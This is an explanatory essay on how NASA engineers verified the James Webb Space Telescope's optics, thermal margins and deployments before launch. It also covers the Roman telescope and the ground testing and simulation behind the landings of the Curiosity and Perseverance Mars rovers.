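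The results went into an error budget. For sharp images at a wavelength of 2 micrometres, the total wavefront error in NIRCam, the near-infrared camera, had to stay below 150 nanometres (nm). The engineers allowed 99 nm for fixed errors in the telescope and camera, 58 for thermal distortion, 13 for vibrations that change the mirrors' shape or alignment, and 69 for image motion. They kept 66 in reserve for verification errors and surprises. Independent errors combine as squares:

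√(99² + 58² + 13² + 69² + 66²) ≈ 150

The reserve is smaller than it looks. If every other item had reached its full allowance, the total would have been 135 nm, leaving only 15 nm to spare.

A joined model contains only the connections that analysts put into it. Because money was short, the project designed the spacecraft body late, and analysts did not have a detailed model of it until after the critical design review of April 2010. They then found that vibrations from a refrigerator's compressor, at about 30 cycles a second, could travel through its heat pipes, bypass the vibration isolators and reach the telescope. Nobody wanted to change the hardware that late, so the team planned to adjust the compressor's speed in orbit, which was possible because the refrigerator had spare cooling capacity. The adjustment proved unnecessary because the telescope's pointing jittered by only about a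 thousandth of an arcsecond, roughly a sixth of the allowance.

### Measuring the telescope in Chamber A

The telescope hung from the chamber's ceiling with its primary mirror facing up. An interferometer nearly 16 metres above the mirror, at its centre of curvature, had all 18 segments in view at once and measured their shapes and the small steps and tilts between neighbours. Each of its pixels covered about 30 millimetres of mirror, so engineers relied on earlier tests of single segments to measure finer ripples.

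The team used photogrammetry for alignment, which triangulates positions from photographs. Eight cameras on four rotating booms photographed targets on the edges of the mirrors and on the housing of the optics behind them. The team used these pictures to locate the primary and secondary mirrors, relative to that housing, to about 100 micrometres.

The closest approach to an end-to-end test was the "pass-and-a-half". A light source near the middle of the telescope, where the first two mirrors bring starlight to an intermediate focus, shone outwards via the secondary and primary mirrors. Three flat mirrors at the top of the chamber sent the light back through the entire telescope to the instruments. Each flat was only 1.5 metres wide and hung over a point where three primary mirror segments met, so the test sampled parts of nine of the 18 segments. The position of the source blurred the images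 badly, but engineers could calculate the blur and allow for it. The test could not prove that Webb met its 150 nm budget, but it could expose a gross error in the assembled optics, as the cheap tests proposed for Hubble in 1981 would have done.

*The James Webb Space Telescope Mission* (McElwain, Feinberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a strict rule, also influenced by Hubble, that the equipment used to verify an optic had to be independent of the equipment used to make it. Three separate set-ups measured every segment at room temperature. In the cold, a facility at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and the interferometer at Johnson measured every segment, and the pass-and-a-half test added a partial third check. Barto and colleagues describe a matrix in which the team recorded each measurement with its uncertainty and checked that later results agreed with earlier ones. A disagreement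 like the one between Hubble's null correctors would have required an investigation, even if people trusted one instrument more than the other.

### Removing gravity, and mirrors that move

To remove the effect of gravity, engineers used a structural model to calculate how far each mirror sagged, then subtracted the sag from the measured shape. A mistake in the model would have made the corrected shape wrong even if the measurement was good. McElwain and colleagues later compared a map of the errors across the primary mirror measured in space with the gravity-corrected map from the cold ground tests, and the two agreed closely.

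The alignment needed a similar correction. Each primary segment sits on six actuators that can move and tilt it in any direction, and a seventh adjusts its curvature. The secondary mirror has six more, for a total of 132. Engineers recorded the actuator positions that aligned the telescope in Chamber A and subtracted the effect of gravity. After launch, they moved the mirrors to the corrected positions and then refined the alignment using images of stars.

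Webb's mirrors would be moved into their final alignment after launch, so the team had to show on the ground that each optic had the right shape, that the parts without actuators lined up, that the actuators had enough travel to correct the rest, and that the alignment software worked. The tests left a total uncertainty of about 69 nm, nearly half the 150 nm budget, but most of it was in broad, smooth errors that the actuators could partly correct.

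Barto and colleagues describe a Monte Carlo analysis in which the team simulated many versions of Webb, varying each measured shape and position within the uncertainty of the test that had measured it. The team then ran the flight alignment software on every simulated telescope and recorded the resulting sharpness and the actuator travel used. They also practised the alignment on a working one-sixth-scale telescope.

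In flight, the largest correction to the height of a segment used 9 percent of the nominal range. One segment had to move 1.2 millimetres sideways, which used 68 percent of the nominal range in that direction.

Adjusting the mirrors after launch could not correct every misalignment. The third mirror is fixed in its housing, so the housing had to be correctly aligned with the instruments before launch. The team measured this alignment with lamps that shone inwards from the intermediate focus. Good images alone would not have shown that the alignment was correct, because a telescope can focus sharply with its mirrors in the wrong places but let in stray light or block part of the field of view.

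### Guarding against a wrong model

For most kinds of analysis, NASA and its contractors each built a model and compared the results. Menzel and colleagues credit this duplication with revealing mistakes and inconsistent assumptions that comparisons with tests had missed. It could not protect against errors in anything both teams used, such as the project's database of material properties. An independent panel of telescope experts also reviewed the optical programme.

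The second safeguard was a model uncertainty factor, a multiplier applied to a model's prediction to cover possible errors in the model. In a hypothetical case, if the model predicts a distortion of 10 nm and the factor is 1.5, the budget must allow for 15 nm. Webb's factors depended on how mature the design was and how far tests had validated the model. Some came from experience with earlier spacecraft. To help set the factor for thermal distortion, analysts ran the model repeatedly, varying the carbon-fibre structure's thermal expansion within its known statistical spread, and checked how much the prediction changed.

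Too much caution can also mislead. In their 2024 paper, Menzel and colleagues warn that teams commonly hide safety factors inside the models they hand over. An analyst who overstates a heat leak is cautious about how warm a mirror will get, but may be too optimistic about whether a nearby motor will stay warm enough to turn. When engineers combine such models, the hidden factors may add up or cancel, and nobody can tell how much margin is left. They recommend that every team also supply a best estimate without safety factors. Webb's secondary mirror turned out nearly 5 K colder than predicted, possibly because analysts had deliberately overstated the heat flowing along its cables.

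Worst-case runs can also leave out ordinary situations. While Webb was still unfolding, its solar array produced less power than the operators expected. Analysts had calculated the array's temperature in that half-open state, but nobody had worked out how that temperature would affect the power output.

### The margin on NIRCam's radiator

NIRCam cools its detectors without a refrigerator, using a metal strap that carries their heat to a radiator facing dark space. A perfectly black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. That is 459 watts per square metre at room temperature (300 K), but only 0.11 at 37 K, about the temperature of NIRCam's radiator. A few hundredths of a watt conducted along a cable can therefore use up a large part of the radiator's capacity.

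The usual measure of margin is the heat the radiator can reject at the required temperature, divided by the predicted heat load, minus one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predicted load is 100 milliwatts and the radiator can reject 160. The margin is 60 percent. Webb's engineers set the required margin by adding up four kinds of uncertainty. Suppose they allowed 15 percent for uncertain inputs, 15 for physics the model may represent badly, 10 for workmanship and 10 for the accuracy of the tests. The required margin is then 50 percent, which leaves 10 percentage points for surprises, and the project rates the radiator green.

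Now a more detailed design shows another 10 milliwatts leaking in. The margin falls to 160/110 − 1, or 45 percent, which no longer covers the allowances, and the rating drops to yellow. A test of the core region then confirms how heat flows there, so the engineers cut the allowance for physics from 15 percent to 5. This lowers the required margin to 40 percent, and the rating returns to green without any change to the radiator. If the load had risen to 165 milliwatts, the margin would have been −3 percent, rated red, and testing could have helped only by showing that the load was lower.

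Something close to that last case happened. Cooling margins were already too low at the critical design review, and they kept falling. The worst estimated margin, for the radiator of the fine guidance sensor, another of the instruments, became negative. Fixing this required much more radiator area, which would fit only on an extra panel assembly that had to unfold in space. The change added significant mass, when spare mass was also scarce, and another deployment that had to work.

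The engineers changed their accounting at the same time, separating the margin on heat loads from the margin on cooling capacity, so percentages from before and after the change may not be directly comparable. They had set themselves a target of 60 percent at the end of the design phase, after allowing for known uncertainties in the leaks. Just before launch, they predicted more than 80 percent. According to the 2024 paper by Menzel and colleagues, existing standards contained no clear guideline for the cooling margin of a passively cooled system weighing three tonnes.

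Operators use a small heater to bring each instrument to its target temperature, so it is only weak evidence for the thermal model that NIRCam settled at 38.52 K in orbit, against a prediction of 38.5. The heater setting and the radiator temperature are stronger evidence. The heater needed the predicted 14 milliwatts, and the radiator reached 37.1 K where the model gave 37.0. Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, that 0.1 K difference corresponds to about 1 percent more heat, if the radiator's surface is as modelled. The engineers inferred from such readings that the heat leaks were as expected and the margin was still there, but they did not measure the margin directly.

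### What the cold test caught

In Chamber A, the telescope's wavefront drifted and wobbled in ways the models had not predicted, although its images should have stayed steady. The temperature changes Webb would undergo in orbit were too small for the chamber to reproduce accurately, so the team had applied larger ones to test whether the models could predict the effects.

One drift came from the "frill", a skirt of thin plastic film around the primary mirror that blocks light from behind. The film cooled much faster than the heavy frame that holds the mirrors. Parts of it had too little slack, so it pulled tight as it shrank and strained the frame. This was a workmanship error, so no model of the design could have shown it. The drawings and fitting procedures needed more attention than those for such films usually get. Technicians added slack afterwards. The repair flew without another cold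 test, a risk that reviewers judged acceptably low.

The other disturbance rose and fell over minutes, in step with heaters in the warm electronics compartment. Most of it came from the test setup, which held the compartment on a rigid mounting that it would not have in flight. McElwain and colleagues give only this explanation, but Menzel and colleagues (2024) add that some strain also reached the mirror's frame through the cables connecting it to the compartment. Engineers loosened the cables and made the heaters hold a steadier temperature. The small wobble that remains in orbit is well within the requirements, but it limits the precision of one kind of observation, measuring how much a star dims when a planet passes in front of it.

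The test also revealed sudden small tilts of single segments. Nobody has fully explained these, though engineers suspect that joints stick and then slip as they release stress left over from cooling. As they expected, more tilts occurred in flight. In the first months of science, the team realigned the mirrors about once every two and a half weeks, mainly because of large tilts.

### Prediction and flight

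In May 2022 the team tested Webb's stability in orbit by holding the telescope in its hottest attitude for several days, then turning it to a cold one and measuring how its optics changed. The table combines the results with other readings from the first months. Its first two rows come from Menzel et al. (2024), and the others from Menzel et al. (2023) and McElwain et al. (2023).

| Quantity | Predicted | Measured in orbit |
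|---|---|---|
| Slow wavefront change after a worst-case turn | 14.6 nm | 18 nm |
| Time constant of that change | 5 to 6 days | 1.5 to 2 days |
| Wavefront change caused by the frill | 9 nm | 4 to 4.5 nm |
| Wobble caused by the heaters | 3.5 nm | 2.5 nm |
| Temperature of NIRCam's radiator | 37.0 K | 37.1 K |
| Heat load on the mid-infrared instrument's refrigerator | 124 mW | 119 mW |

The slow change was about a quarter larger than the prediction of 14.4 nm given in the 2023 paper by Menzel and colleagues. McElwain and colleagues put the prediction at 17 nm, which would make the error much smaller. According to Menzel and colleagues, the predictions already included model uncertainty factors, so in this case the factor did not cover the error. The root sum of squares of the slow change, the frill and the heaters is about 17.4 nm as predicted and 18.6 nm as measured. The totals agree better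 than the parts do because the effect of the frill was overestimated and the slow change was underestimated.

The measured 18 nm is well below the 54 nm requirement, but the requirement applies at the end of the mission's required life, when years in space will have degraded the materials, and the measurement comes from a new telescope. The papers also give different limits. The 2024 paper lists 54 nm as the requirement in a table, although its text gives an allocation of about 50 nm. The 2023 paper gives 50 nm as the allocation and 54 nm as the end-of-life error that engineers projected from the flight data. If the 2023 paper is right, the error may eventually be slightly above its allocation. Webb could probably tolerate that, since its images are now as sharp as its mirror's size permits at wavelengths down to 1.1 micrometres, and the requirement was to achieve this only down to 2 micrometres.

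The predicted time constant, which is the time a change that gradually levels off takes to complete 63 percent of its course, was too long by a factor of about three. Engineers had validated the model of steady temperatures but not the model of how quickly the telescope moves from one steady state to another, because that test would have been too complex. If the drift follows a simple exponential curve, the measured time constant of 34 hours means that half the drift happens in the first day. With a time constant of five or six days, the share would have been between 15 and 18 percent. Webb therefore drifts by about 9 nm in the first day after a worst-case turn, whereas the models implied 2 or 3 nm.

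The error did no harm because the total drift was small. The requirements also allowed the concentration of light in a star's image to vary by up to 2 percent over 24 hours, and in flight it typically varies by 0.2 percent. With less margin in the design, an unvalidated timing model could have been a serious problem.

### A light path between two models

Webb's stray-light problem began when the NIRCam team and the observatory contractor assumed different designs for the telescope. NIRCam was already under way, so the contractor changed the telescope to suit it. Engineers later realised that the change had opened a "rogue path", along which light from the sky could pass the secondary mirror and strike the small mirrors that feed the instruments. Redesigning the telescope again would have been a major undertaking, so they added masks to block the light.

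They then had to check that the masks worked. The observatory's stray-light model included the optical path through each instrument but not the surrounding structure, because the extra surfaces would have made the model unmanageable. Analysts used it to confirm that light from the rogue path did not enter the instruments' optics directly. The instrument teams checked the view outwards from their instruments towards the revised telescope. Neither check covered light that came in along the path, glanced off a baffle or mount inside an instrument, and then reached a detector. Even black coatings reflect a noticeable share of infrared light at shallow angles.

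The NIRCam team found the unwanted light in its first images from orbit. Images from another instrument, NIRISS, showed a streak that astronomers called the "light saber". The unwanted light is below the required limit, and observers can mostly avoid it by scheduling observations when no bright star is in the small patch of sky from which it enters. In a 2024 paper, Menzel and colleagues conclude that the masks and the avoidance zones would have been unnecessary if the teams had properly specified the interface between telescope and instruments at the start.

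## Webb's deployments, rehearsed under Earth's gravity

Webb's cold optics would have been useless if the observatory had failed to unfold. The nose cone of its Ariane 5 rocket was about 5 metres wide, so the 6.6-metre mirror and the sunshield had to travel folded. In the two weeks after launch, Webb made 50 major deployments using 178 release mechanisms, 107 of which held down the sunshield's membranes. In their 2024 paper, Menzel and colleagues count 344 potential single-point failures, 295 of them tied to deployment and most of those in the sunshield.

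Designers gave every motor, sensor and release mechanism a second electrical circuit, but a second circuit cannot free a pin jammed in its hole. Kalia, Evans and colleagues explain in *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms* that the sunshield could not have the kind of mechanical backup the mirrors had.

### Two weeks of unfolding

Webb deployed its solar array first, about half an hour after launch. This was the only urgent step, because the battery could run the observatory for no more than 13 hours. It was also the only step that the onboard software started by itself. Controllers commanded the rest from the ground and checked the data as they went.

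Menzel and colleagues (2023) give the deployment sequence by day. On the third day, two long pallets carrying the folded sunshield swung down from the sides of the telescope. On the fourth, a telescoping tower lifted the telescope about 1.5 metres clear of the spacecraft body. From the fifth day, 107 devices released the sunshield membranes in groups. Each device was a pin through holes in the folded film, which is 0.025 millimetres thick in three of the five layers. Protective covers rolled out of the way, and two booms pulled the membranes out to either side. Motors then tightened the layers one after another with 90 cables, 15 at each of six corners. The tripod that carries the secondary mirror unfolded on the tenth day, and the two side wings of the primary mirror unfolded last.

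### Supporting the weight

Many of these parts cannot support their own weight while they move, so engineers on the ground use gravity offloading, which supports the hardware so that it moves or sits almost as if weightless. The supports add forces of their own. Suppose a 50-kilogram panel hangs from a cable that runs over a pulley to a 50-kilogram counterweight. The weights cancel, but the hinge must now move 100 kilograms instead of 50. The pulley carries about 1,000 newtons, and if friction equals 1 percent of that load, the hinge must overcome an extra 10 newtons, which may be a large share of the force a gentle spring can supply.

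A hoist on an overhead rail avoids the extra counterweight. But if the hoist lags behind the panel, its cable hangs at an angle and pulls the panel back toward the point below the hoist. The panel then seems stiffer than it will be in space. Supports can also make the hardware look better than it is by steadying a part that would otherwise wobble.

Jesse Leitner and Tupper Hyde, two NASA Goddard chief engineers from outside the project, describe the limits of these methods in *How NASA Decided Webb Was Ready* (Aerospace America, 2022). Rails, pulleys and cables take the weight off only where they are attached. Webb was so large and flexible that it sagged out of its specified shape under gravity.

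The supports also determined the hardware's orientation. Engineers could unfold the secondary mirror's tripod only when the telescope was on its side, and the primary mirror's wings only when the telescope was upright. Once they joined the telescope to the sunshield, the whole observatory had to stay upright, so they could no longer unfold the tripod fully. Instead, they ran a "flinch" test, in which the tripod began to move but its launch locks stayed closed.

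No practical set of supports could carry the membranes, so engineers calculated how a good membrane should sag under gravity and compared that shape with the one they measured. A match supported the model, but they could still only calculate the shape in orbit. The membranes' movement during deployment was harder to predict than their final shape. On Earth, loose film and slack cable hang downwards. In weightlessness, a springy crease or a slight tug can send them almost anywhere, including into a mechanism. Gravity can also hide a fault by supplying the cable tension a mechanism needs to finish its movement, when the same cable would be slack in orbit.

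### Unfolding before and after the shaking

Engineers unfolded Webb's spacecraft body and sunshield, folded them again, and exposed them to the vibration and noise of a launch. After a thermal vacuum test, they unfolded everything a second time. They also unfolded the telescope and its instruments before and after vibration and noise tests, then sent them to Houston for the cold test. Later, they unfolded the complete observatory before and after its own vibration and noise tests.

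Engineers unfold the hardware before the vibration test to check that the mechanisms work as built, and again afterward to check whether a launch would damage them. Without the first unfolding, they could not tell whether the shaking had caused a fault or the fault had been there from the start.

The flight sunshield's first unfolding, in November 2017, revealed a design fault that a full-size practice sunshield had not. As a motor tightened the first layer, a clip of curled plastic film held a cable longer than intended, and the springs that keep the cable under tension reached the end of their travel. When the clip let go, the cable went slack, looped around the spring housing of a neighbouring cable and caught there. Menzel and colleagues judge that such a snag in orbit would have been a severe failure. Engineers added guards near the springs and resized the clips to release at the right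 force. They also checked what happened to the slack in every tensioning cable, and rerouted some of the cables.

The next fault appeared in April 2018, when fasteners on the covers that protect the folded membranes failed in vibration tests. An unfolding test before those tests could not have revealed the fault. Kalia and colleagues write that dozens of screws came loose and that an independent review blamed human error.

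The folded sunshield also faced a launch hazard that nobody had foreseen when the project began. Late in 2016, data from other rockets suggested that more air than expected remained inside the nose cone when it split open. Air trapped between the membranes would then make them billow and strain the pins, and a damaged pin might not release. Arianespace, which ran the launch, agreed to fly precise pressure sensors on earlier missions. They recorded residual pressures of up to 0.58 millibars, which is equivalent to the weight of about 6 kilograms on every square metre. Arianespace changed the vents, and Northrop Grumman showed by analysis and test that the membranes and pins could take the remaining load. The work took about two years. On Webb's own launch the pressure stayed below the new limit.

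### Release devices that fire once

Most of the release mechanisms contained a non-explosive actuator, which releases with less of a jolt than an explosive bolt. A rod under tension holds the folded parts together. The two halves of a split spool grip the end of the rod, and a tightly wound wire keeps the halves together. Two fuse wires, each on its own circuit, hold the winding in place. When current burns through either fuse, the winding springs loose, the spool comes apart and the rod is free.

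In October 2019, during the second unfolding of the flight sunshield, engineers fired the small actuators in the 107 membrane devices using only their backup circuits. One device did not release until they fired its main circuit. Kalia and colleagues class this as a failure, but Menzel and colleagues do not, because controllers would fire both circuits in flight. If the engineers had followed the flight procedure and fired both circuits together, they would have missed the fault.

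People had trusted this type of device because it had flown on earlier spacecraft. Engineers now carried out a failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team lists every way each part could fail, works out the consequences, and asks what would prevent or reveal the failure. They found several previously unknown failure modes. Many concerned how the two fuse wires reacted, so the backup had its own weaknesses. The manufacturer changed the arrangement of the fuses and requalified the device.

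Four of the largest actuators clamped the telescope and instruments, about 3,000 kilograms, to the spacecraft body during launch. This required very high tension, which stored a lot of energy in each actuator's stretched rod. Although the tension was within the device's specification, the jolt in test firings exceeded the allowed level. After a long investigation, engineers modified the design and put it through a new qualification programme.

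Each actuator can be fired only once, so after the last ground test technicians had to reset all 178 of Webb's release mechanisms with unfired ones. The tests could therefore show only that other actuators of the same type worked. Evidence that the flight actuators would work had to come largely from how they were built and installed.

### Checking the assembly work

Most of the failure modes arose in final assembly and installation. The project therefore analysed the assembly process in the same way as the design, asking how a technician could get each step wrong. Workers had been winding the restraining wire of the largest actuators by hand, with inconsistent results. New tools and machines made the winding repeatable.

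Kalia and colleagues also quantify the risk that a defect reaches orbit, which happens only if somebody makes a mistake and every later inspection misses it. If a step goes wrong once in 100 times and each of two inspections misses one such defect in ten, one device in 10,000 flies with that defect. Engineers combined such figures for all the steps and estimated that each device would work with a probability of 0.9994 to 0.9996, depending on its type. The supplier's estimate had used no data from tests or from service. Even at these probabilities, the risk adds up over 178 devices. The method assumes that inspections fail independently, which is doubtful if two inspectors rely on the same unclear photograph.

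The project set the strictness of its checks by how much depended on each step. NASA's specialists reviewed the data afterwards for some steps and watched the work for others. At the strictest level, technicians had to wait for NASA to sign off before continuing, because the next step would close off the area. Reviewers examined photographs and videos of each release mechanism being reset, and specialists went through about 600 inspection points at the launch site in French Guiana. Hubble's quality inspectors, by contrast, had been locked out of the room where the faulty measuring device was assembled.

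Folding the sunshield needed the same care. Menzel and colleagues compare it to a parachute, because its success depends on the final packing and nobody can test that packing without undoing it. Technicians therefore tried different methods on the full-size replica until they had one they could repeat. A record showing that they had folded the flight sunshield the same way made the successful practice runs evidence that it would open too, although they could still have made a mistake that nobody noticed.

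The replica also spared the flight membranes some wear. But the rehearsals left out some conditions of the real job, such as working from lifting platforms and keeping clear of delicate, clean hardware, so the project team learned late how long the folding would take.

### Deciding against another test

In December 2020, Goddard's director asked Leitner and Hyde to assess the remaining risks. One question was whether to unfold the sunshield again. No deployment test had gone entirely to plan, and each had led engineers to correct or improve something. Some changes came after the last full deployment, so nobody had tested them on the fully unfolded observatory. Many people expected NASA to repeat the test until it succeeded several times in a row.

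Leitner and Hyde concluded that another test would almost certainly increase the risk. The film degraded with repeated folding and handling, and the later anomalies came increasingly from gravity, wear and the strain on the people doing the work. Even after a perfect test, technicians would have refolded the membranes and fitted new release devices, so what flew would again have been untested.

Their assessment put the risk that a failed deployment would ruin the mission in NASA's lowest likelihood band, 0.1 to 2 percent. They rated an overlooked interaction that would only degrade performance as more likely. These were judgements, since no similar observatory had flown. Webb's later success is consistent with them, but success would also have been likely if the true chance of failure had been 10 percent.

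### January 2022

Webb's solar array opened several minutes early. According to The Space Review, the software was set to open it at a fixed time or when the spacecraft reached a certain attitude, and the launch was so accurate that the spacecraft reached that attitude before the set time. The array produced less power than expected, so controllers limited power use until the sunshield was open and then recalibrated the array's regulators.

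Some switches did not signal that the sunshield's covers had rolled up fully, and Webb had no cameras to check them. Engineers had considered cameras, but these would have needed lighting on the dark side and extra cables that leaked heat. The team analysed other data from the spacecraft and repeated the step on the full-size replica. They concluded that the covers had opened and that the switches had given wrong readings because of conditions in orbit that the ground tests had not reproduced.

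Controllers also added a day to the schedule, sending no deployment commands on Sunday 2 January. A team member quoted in *James Webb Space Telescope fully deploys, Northrop Grumman marks sunshield success* (Gebhardt and Warren, 2022) says the team spent the time working out which attitude would bring the hardware into the right temperature range, and how strict that range needed to be. Controllers could wait because analysts had checked beforehand that Webb could safely remain half open for a long time.

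The last mirror wing deployed on 8 January. Kalia and colleagues write that the deployments went without a single hitch. That is a fair description of how the mechanisms performed, but it omits the minor anomalies that Menzel and colleagues report. The measurements below come from Menzel and colleagues' 2023 paper.

| Deployment | Predicted | Ground test | In orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar array, time to open | 37 to 53 s | 42 s | 39 s |
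| Tower, force | 267 to 444 N | 267 N | 285 N |
| Primary mirror, first wing, motor current | 232 mA | 231 mA | 180 mA |
| Primary mirror, second wing, motor current | 232 mA | 300 mA | 250 mA |
| Secondary mirror tripod, motor current | 300 mA | 460 mA | 190 mA |

The tripod's motor drew 37 percent less current in flight than predicted and less than half as much as on the ground, so Menzel and colleagues are generous in describing the flight values as at or near the predictions and the ground tests. All three motor currents in the table were lower in orbit, as one would expect if gravity and the supports had made the motors work harder on the ground. The error was on the safe side, but it shows that a supported test may predict the effort needed in space only roughly.

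### Roman, a telescope with less to unfold

NASA's next large observatory, the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, is designed to avoid much of this difficulty. Its main mirror is the same size as Hubble's, a single rigid piece 2.4 metres across that fits inside a rocket without folding. Roman still has panels, an antenna and a cover to open, but nothing like Webb's five layers of loose film and 90 cables. In 2025, engineers at Goddard tested Roman's telescope, instruments and spacecraft body together in one thermal vacuum chamber, whereas Webb's telescope and spacecraft body needed separate chambers. The tradeoff is a smaller and warmer telescope, which cannot see as far into the infrared as Webb.

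Roman launched on 30 August 2026, months ahead of schedule (Boyle, *Roman Rises! Five Things to Know About NASA's New Space Telescope*, 2026). It separated from its rocket after 31 minutes and began a three-month journey to the region of space where Webb operates (collectSPACE, *NASA launches Roman Space Telescope to provide wide view of cosmos*, 2026).

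## Curiosity and Perseverance: landings assembled from separate tests

Controllers cannot pause a landing on Mars the way they could stop for a day between Webb's deployments. NASA's rovers Curiosity and Perseverance, which landed in August 2012 and February 2021, each took about seven minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground. A command sent from Earth during this phase, called entry, descent and landing (EDL), would have arrived too late to help.

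### Seven minutes

Curiosity entered the atmosphere 125 km up at 5.8 km per second, inside a capsule with a heat shield in front and a cover, the backshell, behind. The capsule had already dropped two weights to shift its centre of mass to one side, which made it fly at a tilt and produce lift. The onboard computer rolled the capsule to direct this lift and steer towards the target, which no earlier Mars lander had done. The capsule then dropped six more weights to straighten up, and at 1.7 times the speed of sound (Mach 1.7) a mortar fired out a parachute 21.5 metres across. At about Mach 0.7 the heat shield fell away and a radar began scanning for the ground.

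Burkhart and Casoliva describe the next steps in *MSL DSENDS EDL Analysis and Operations*. The descent stage, a frame with eight throttled rocket engines and the rover attached, dropped out of the backshell, moved sideways to avoid it, and slowed to a steady vertical descent. It then lowered the rover on a tether, a manoeuvre called the sky crane. The two descended at 0.75 metres per second until the computer sensed that the ground was carrying the rover's weight. The descent stage then cut the tether and flew a safe distance away. In all, the spacecraft had to fire 59 explosive charges on time.

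Mitcheltree, Steltzner and colleagues, in *Mars Science Laboratory entry, descent and landing system verification and validation program*, say that a meaningful end-to-end flight test is difficult on Earth. The main obstacle is the air. Near the ground, it is about 100 times denser on Earth than on Mars, according to *Mars 2020 Parachute a Go*, a release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built both rovers. Air 37 km above Earth resembles air 10 km above Mars, so a parachute can open in the right conditions at that height, but the rest of the descent would differ from one on Mars. The speed of a steady fall under a parachute varies as the square root of gravity divided by air density. Gravity is 2.6 times stronger on Earth, so near the ground the same parachute would lower the lander at √(2.6/100), or about a sixth, of its Martian speed. The engines would have far less speed to remove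 but 2.6 times the weight to hold up. Engineers could redesign the vehicle for Earth's conditions, but they would then be testing a different vehicle from the one bound for Mars.

### Three domains and an event tree

Perseverance's team built on Curiosity's verification programme. *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation* (Villar, Giovingo and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team divided the problem into domains, three of which covered the spacecraft.

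| Domain | What engineers had to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flight dynamics | The vehicle moves through the Martian air and reaches the ground as intended | Computer simulation of the whole landing |
| Flight system | Computers, software and devices work together and act at the right moments | Testbeds and the assembled spacecraft |
| Subsystems | Each device or piece of software does its own job | Hardware tests and software unit tests |

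A fourth domain covered the people, procedures and tools on Earth. Controllers have a lot to do in the last days before a landing, so they rehearsed that work.

Shared data and software connected the domains. A subsystem test verified a piece of hardware and supplied data to validate the simulation's model of it. The simulation ran the guidance software that would fly, and the testbeds ran the same code with the rest of the flight software and real electronics. No facility was realistic in every respect. The simulation was best at reproducing the physics of flight, and the assembled spacecraft was best at reproducing commands and responses, but the two came together only at Mars.

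That division is sound only if small differences in how the computer carries out its commands hardly affect how the vehicle flies. Curiosity's landing gave some evidence that this is true. The simulation ran two of the flight programs one after the other, while the real computer ran them independently, so a few stages with fixed durations differed by up to 0.11 seconds. Way, in *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* (2013), judged the effect on overall performance negligible.

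The team did not trust the list of requirements to cover everything, so it drew up an "event tree", in effect a tool for validation. The tree starts from a successful landing and works down through every condition and event needed to achieve it. Each requirement matched an entry on the tree, but some entries had no requirement. Engineers had to certify the entries with tests or analysis, and any they could not certify went to a risk review.

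### A landing in the computer

*DSENDS Simulation of Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing* (Burkhart, Aaron and O'Farrell, 2018) calls simulation the only end-to-end representation of a landing other than the landing itself. The main simulation for both rovers was POST2, a program that NASA's Langley Research Center maintains. For Curiosity, it tracked 14 bodies, including the rover, descent stage, parachute, heat shield and each ejected weight.

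Specialists supplied the component models. The guidance team wrote the models of the motion sensors and thrusters and checked them with the people who had built the hardware. Both groups and the simulation team had to sign off on them. The atmosphere came from tables produced by a regional weather model of Mars, with random variations in density, temperature and wind. The parachute model gave the drag at each speed and angle, and simulated pulsing in the canopy's area above Mach 1.4. For the capsule's aerodynamics, the simulation team ran sample cases and sent the output to the model's developer, who confirmed it. This check shows that the team installed the model correctly, but the model's accuracy for Mars depends on the wind-tunnel tests, flow calculations and earlier flights behind it.

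NASA's Mars programme requires at least two complete simulations of each landing. The second, JPL's DSENDS, had more than 30,000 settings for Curiosity, and comparing its results with POST2's could reveal mistakes in entering them. For an earlier design, Striepe, Way and colleagues (2002) had planned in *Mars Smart Lander Simulations for Entry, Descent, and Landing* to cover each critical stage with three simulations, two of the whole landing and one specialised. But Curiosity's guidance team delivered the same thruster and sensor code to both simulation teams, so an error in that code would have produced the same wrong answer twice, much as an error in Webb's shared materials database would have.

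Engineers used Monte Carlo analysis to allow for uncertainty. Each run of Curiosity's simulation drew random values for 682 inputs and recorded 4,834 outputs. A scorecard reduced these to about 700 statistics and compared them with limits, such as 15 g of deceleration on entry and a parachute load of 289 kilonewtons (kN). The simulated landing points also went into an analysis of ground hazards, which engineers could use to calculate a probability of success.

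Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 8,000 runs fail. The estimated chance of failure is 1 percent, with a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99/8,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. If no run fails, the chance of failure is below about 3/8,000, or 0.04 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

These small uncertainties account only for random sampling, not for errors in the models, the assumed ranges or the workmanship. A parachute load of 280 kN counted as acceptable on the scorecard because it was below the limit, but the simulation could not show that the cloth would survive that load, so strength tests had to.

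### Tests that matched one part of Mars

A partial test is useful if it reproduces the conditions that matter to one component. Wind tunnels, for example, can measure a parachute's drag. Dutta's *ASPIRE Parachute Modeling and Comparison to Post-Flight Reconstruction* lists tests of model canopies between 0.8 and 1.6 metres across, at up to Mach 2.6. Most of the models trailed behind a small copy of a lander, because a capsule's wake reduces the drag. One series used two fabrics, one with Curiosity's porosity and one almost airtight, to bracket how the parachutes would behave on Mars. The airtight cloth produced noticeably more drag. Engineers can apply a model's drag coefficient to a full-size canopy with some confidence, but they can learn little from the model's seams and cloth about whether the real one will tear.

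Thin air and weak gravity make little difference to a radar, so engineers could test the landing radar by flying it on aircraft. They used field measurements to build a detailed model called Sulcata, while the main landing simulation kept a simpler, deliberately pessimistic model. They compared the two before launch and found no hidden problem. On Mars, the radar detected the ground from farther away than in the simpler model, as Sulcata had predicted.

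The sky crane was harder to test because it depends on weight. On Earth a 900 kg rover pulls on its tether with about 8,800 newtons, against 3,300 on Mars. A 340 kg dummy would pull with the right force, but it would have too little inertia, so it would swing and bounce differently. Drop tests could show that the tether unwound and the wheels withstood a touchdown, but not how a hovering rocket stage and the rover swinging beneath it would affect each other. The trade magazine Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reported that engineers simulated that motion, partly with a commercial program for modeling machines with moving parts. No sky crane had made a complete landing before Curiosity reached Mars.

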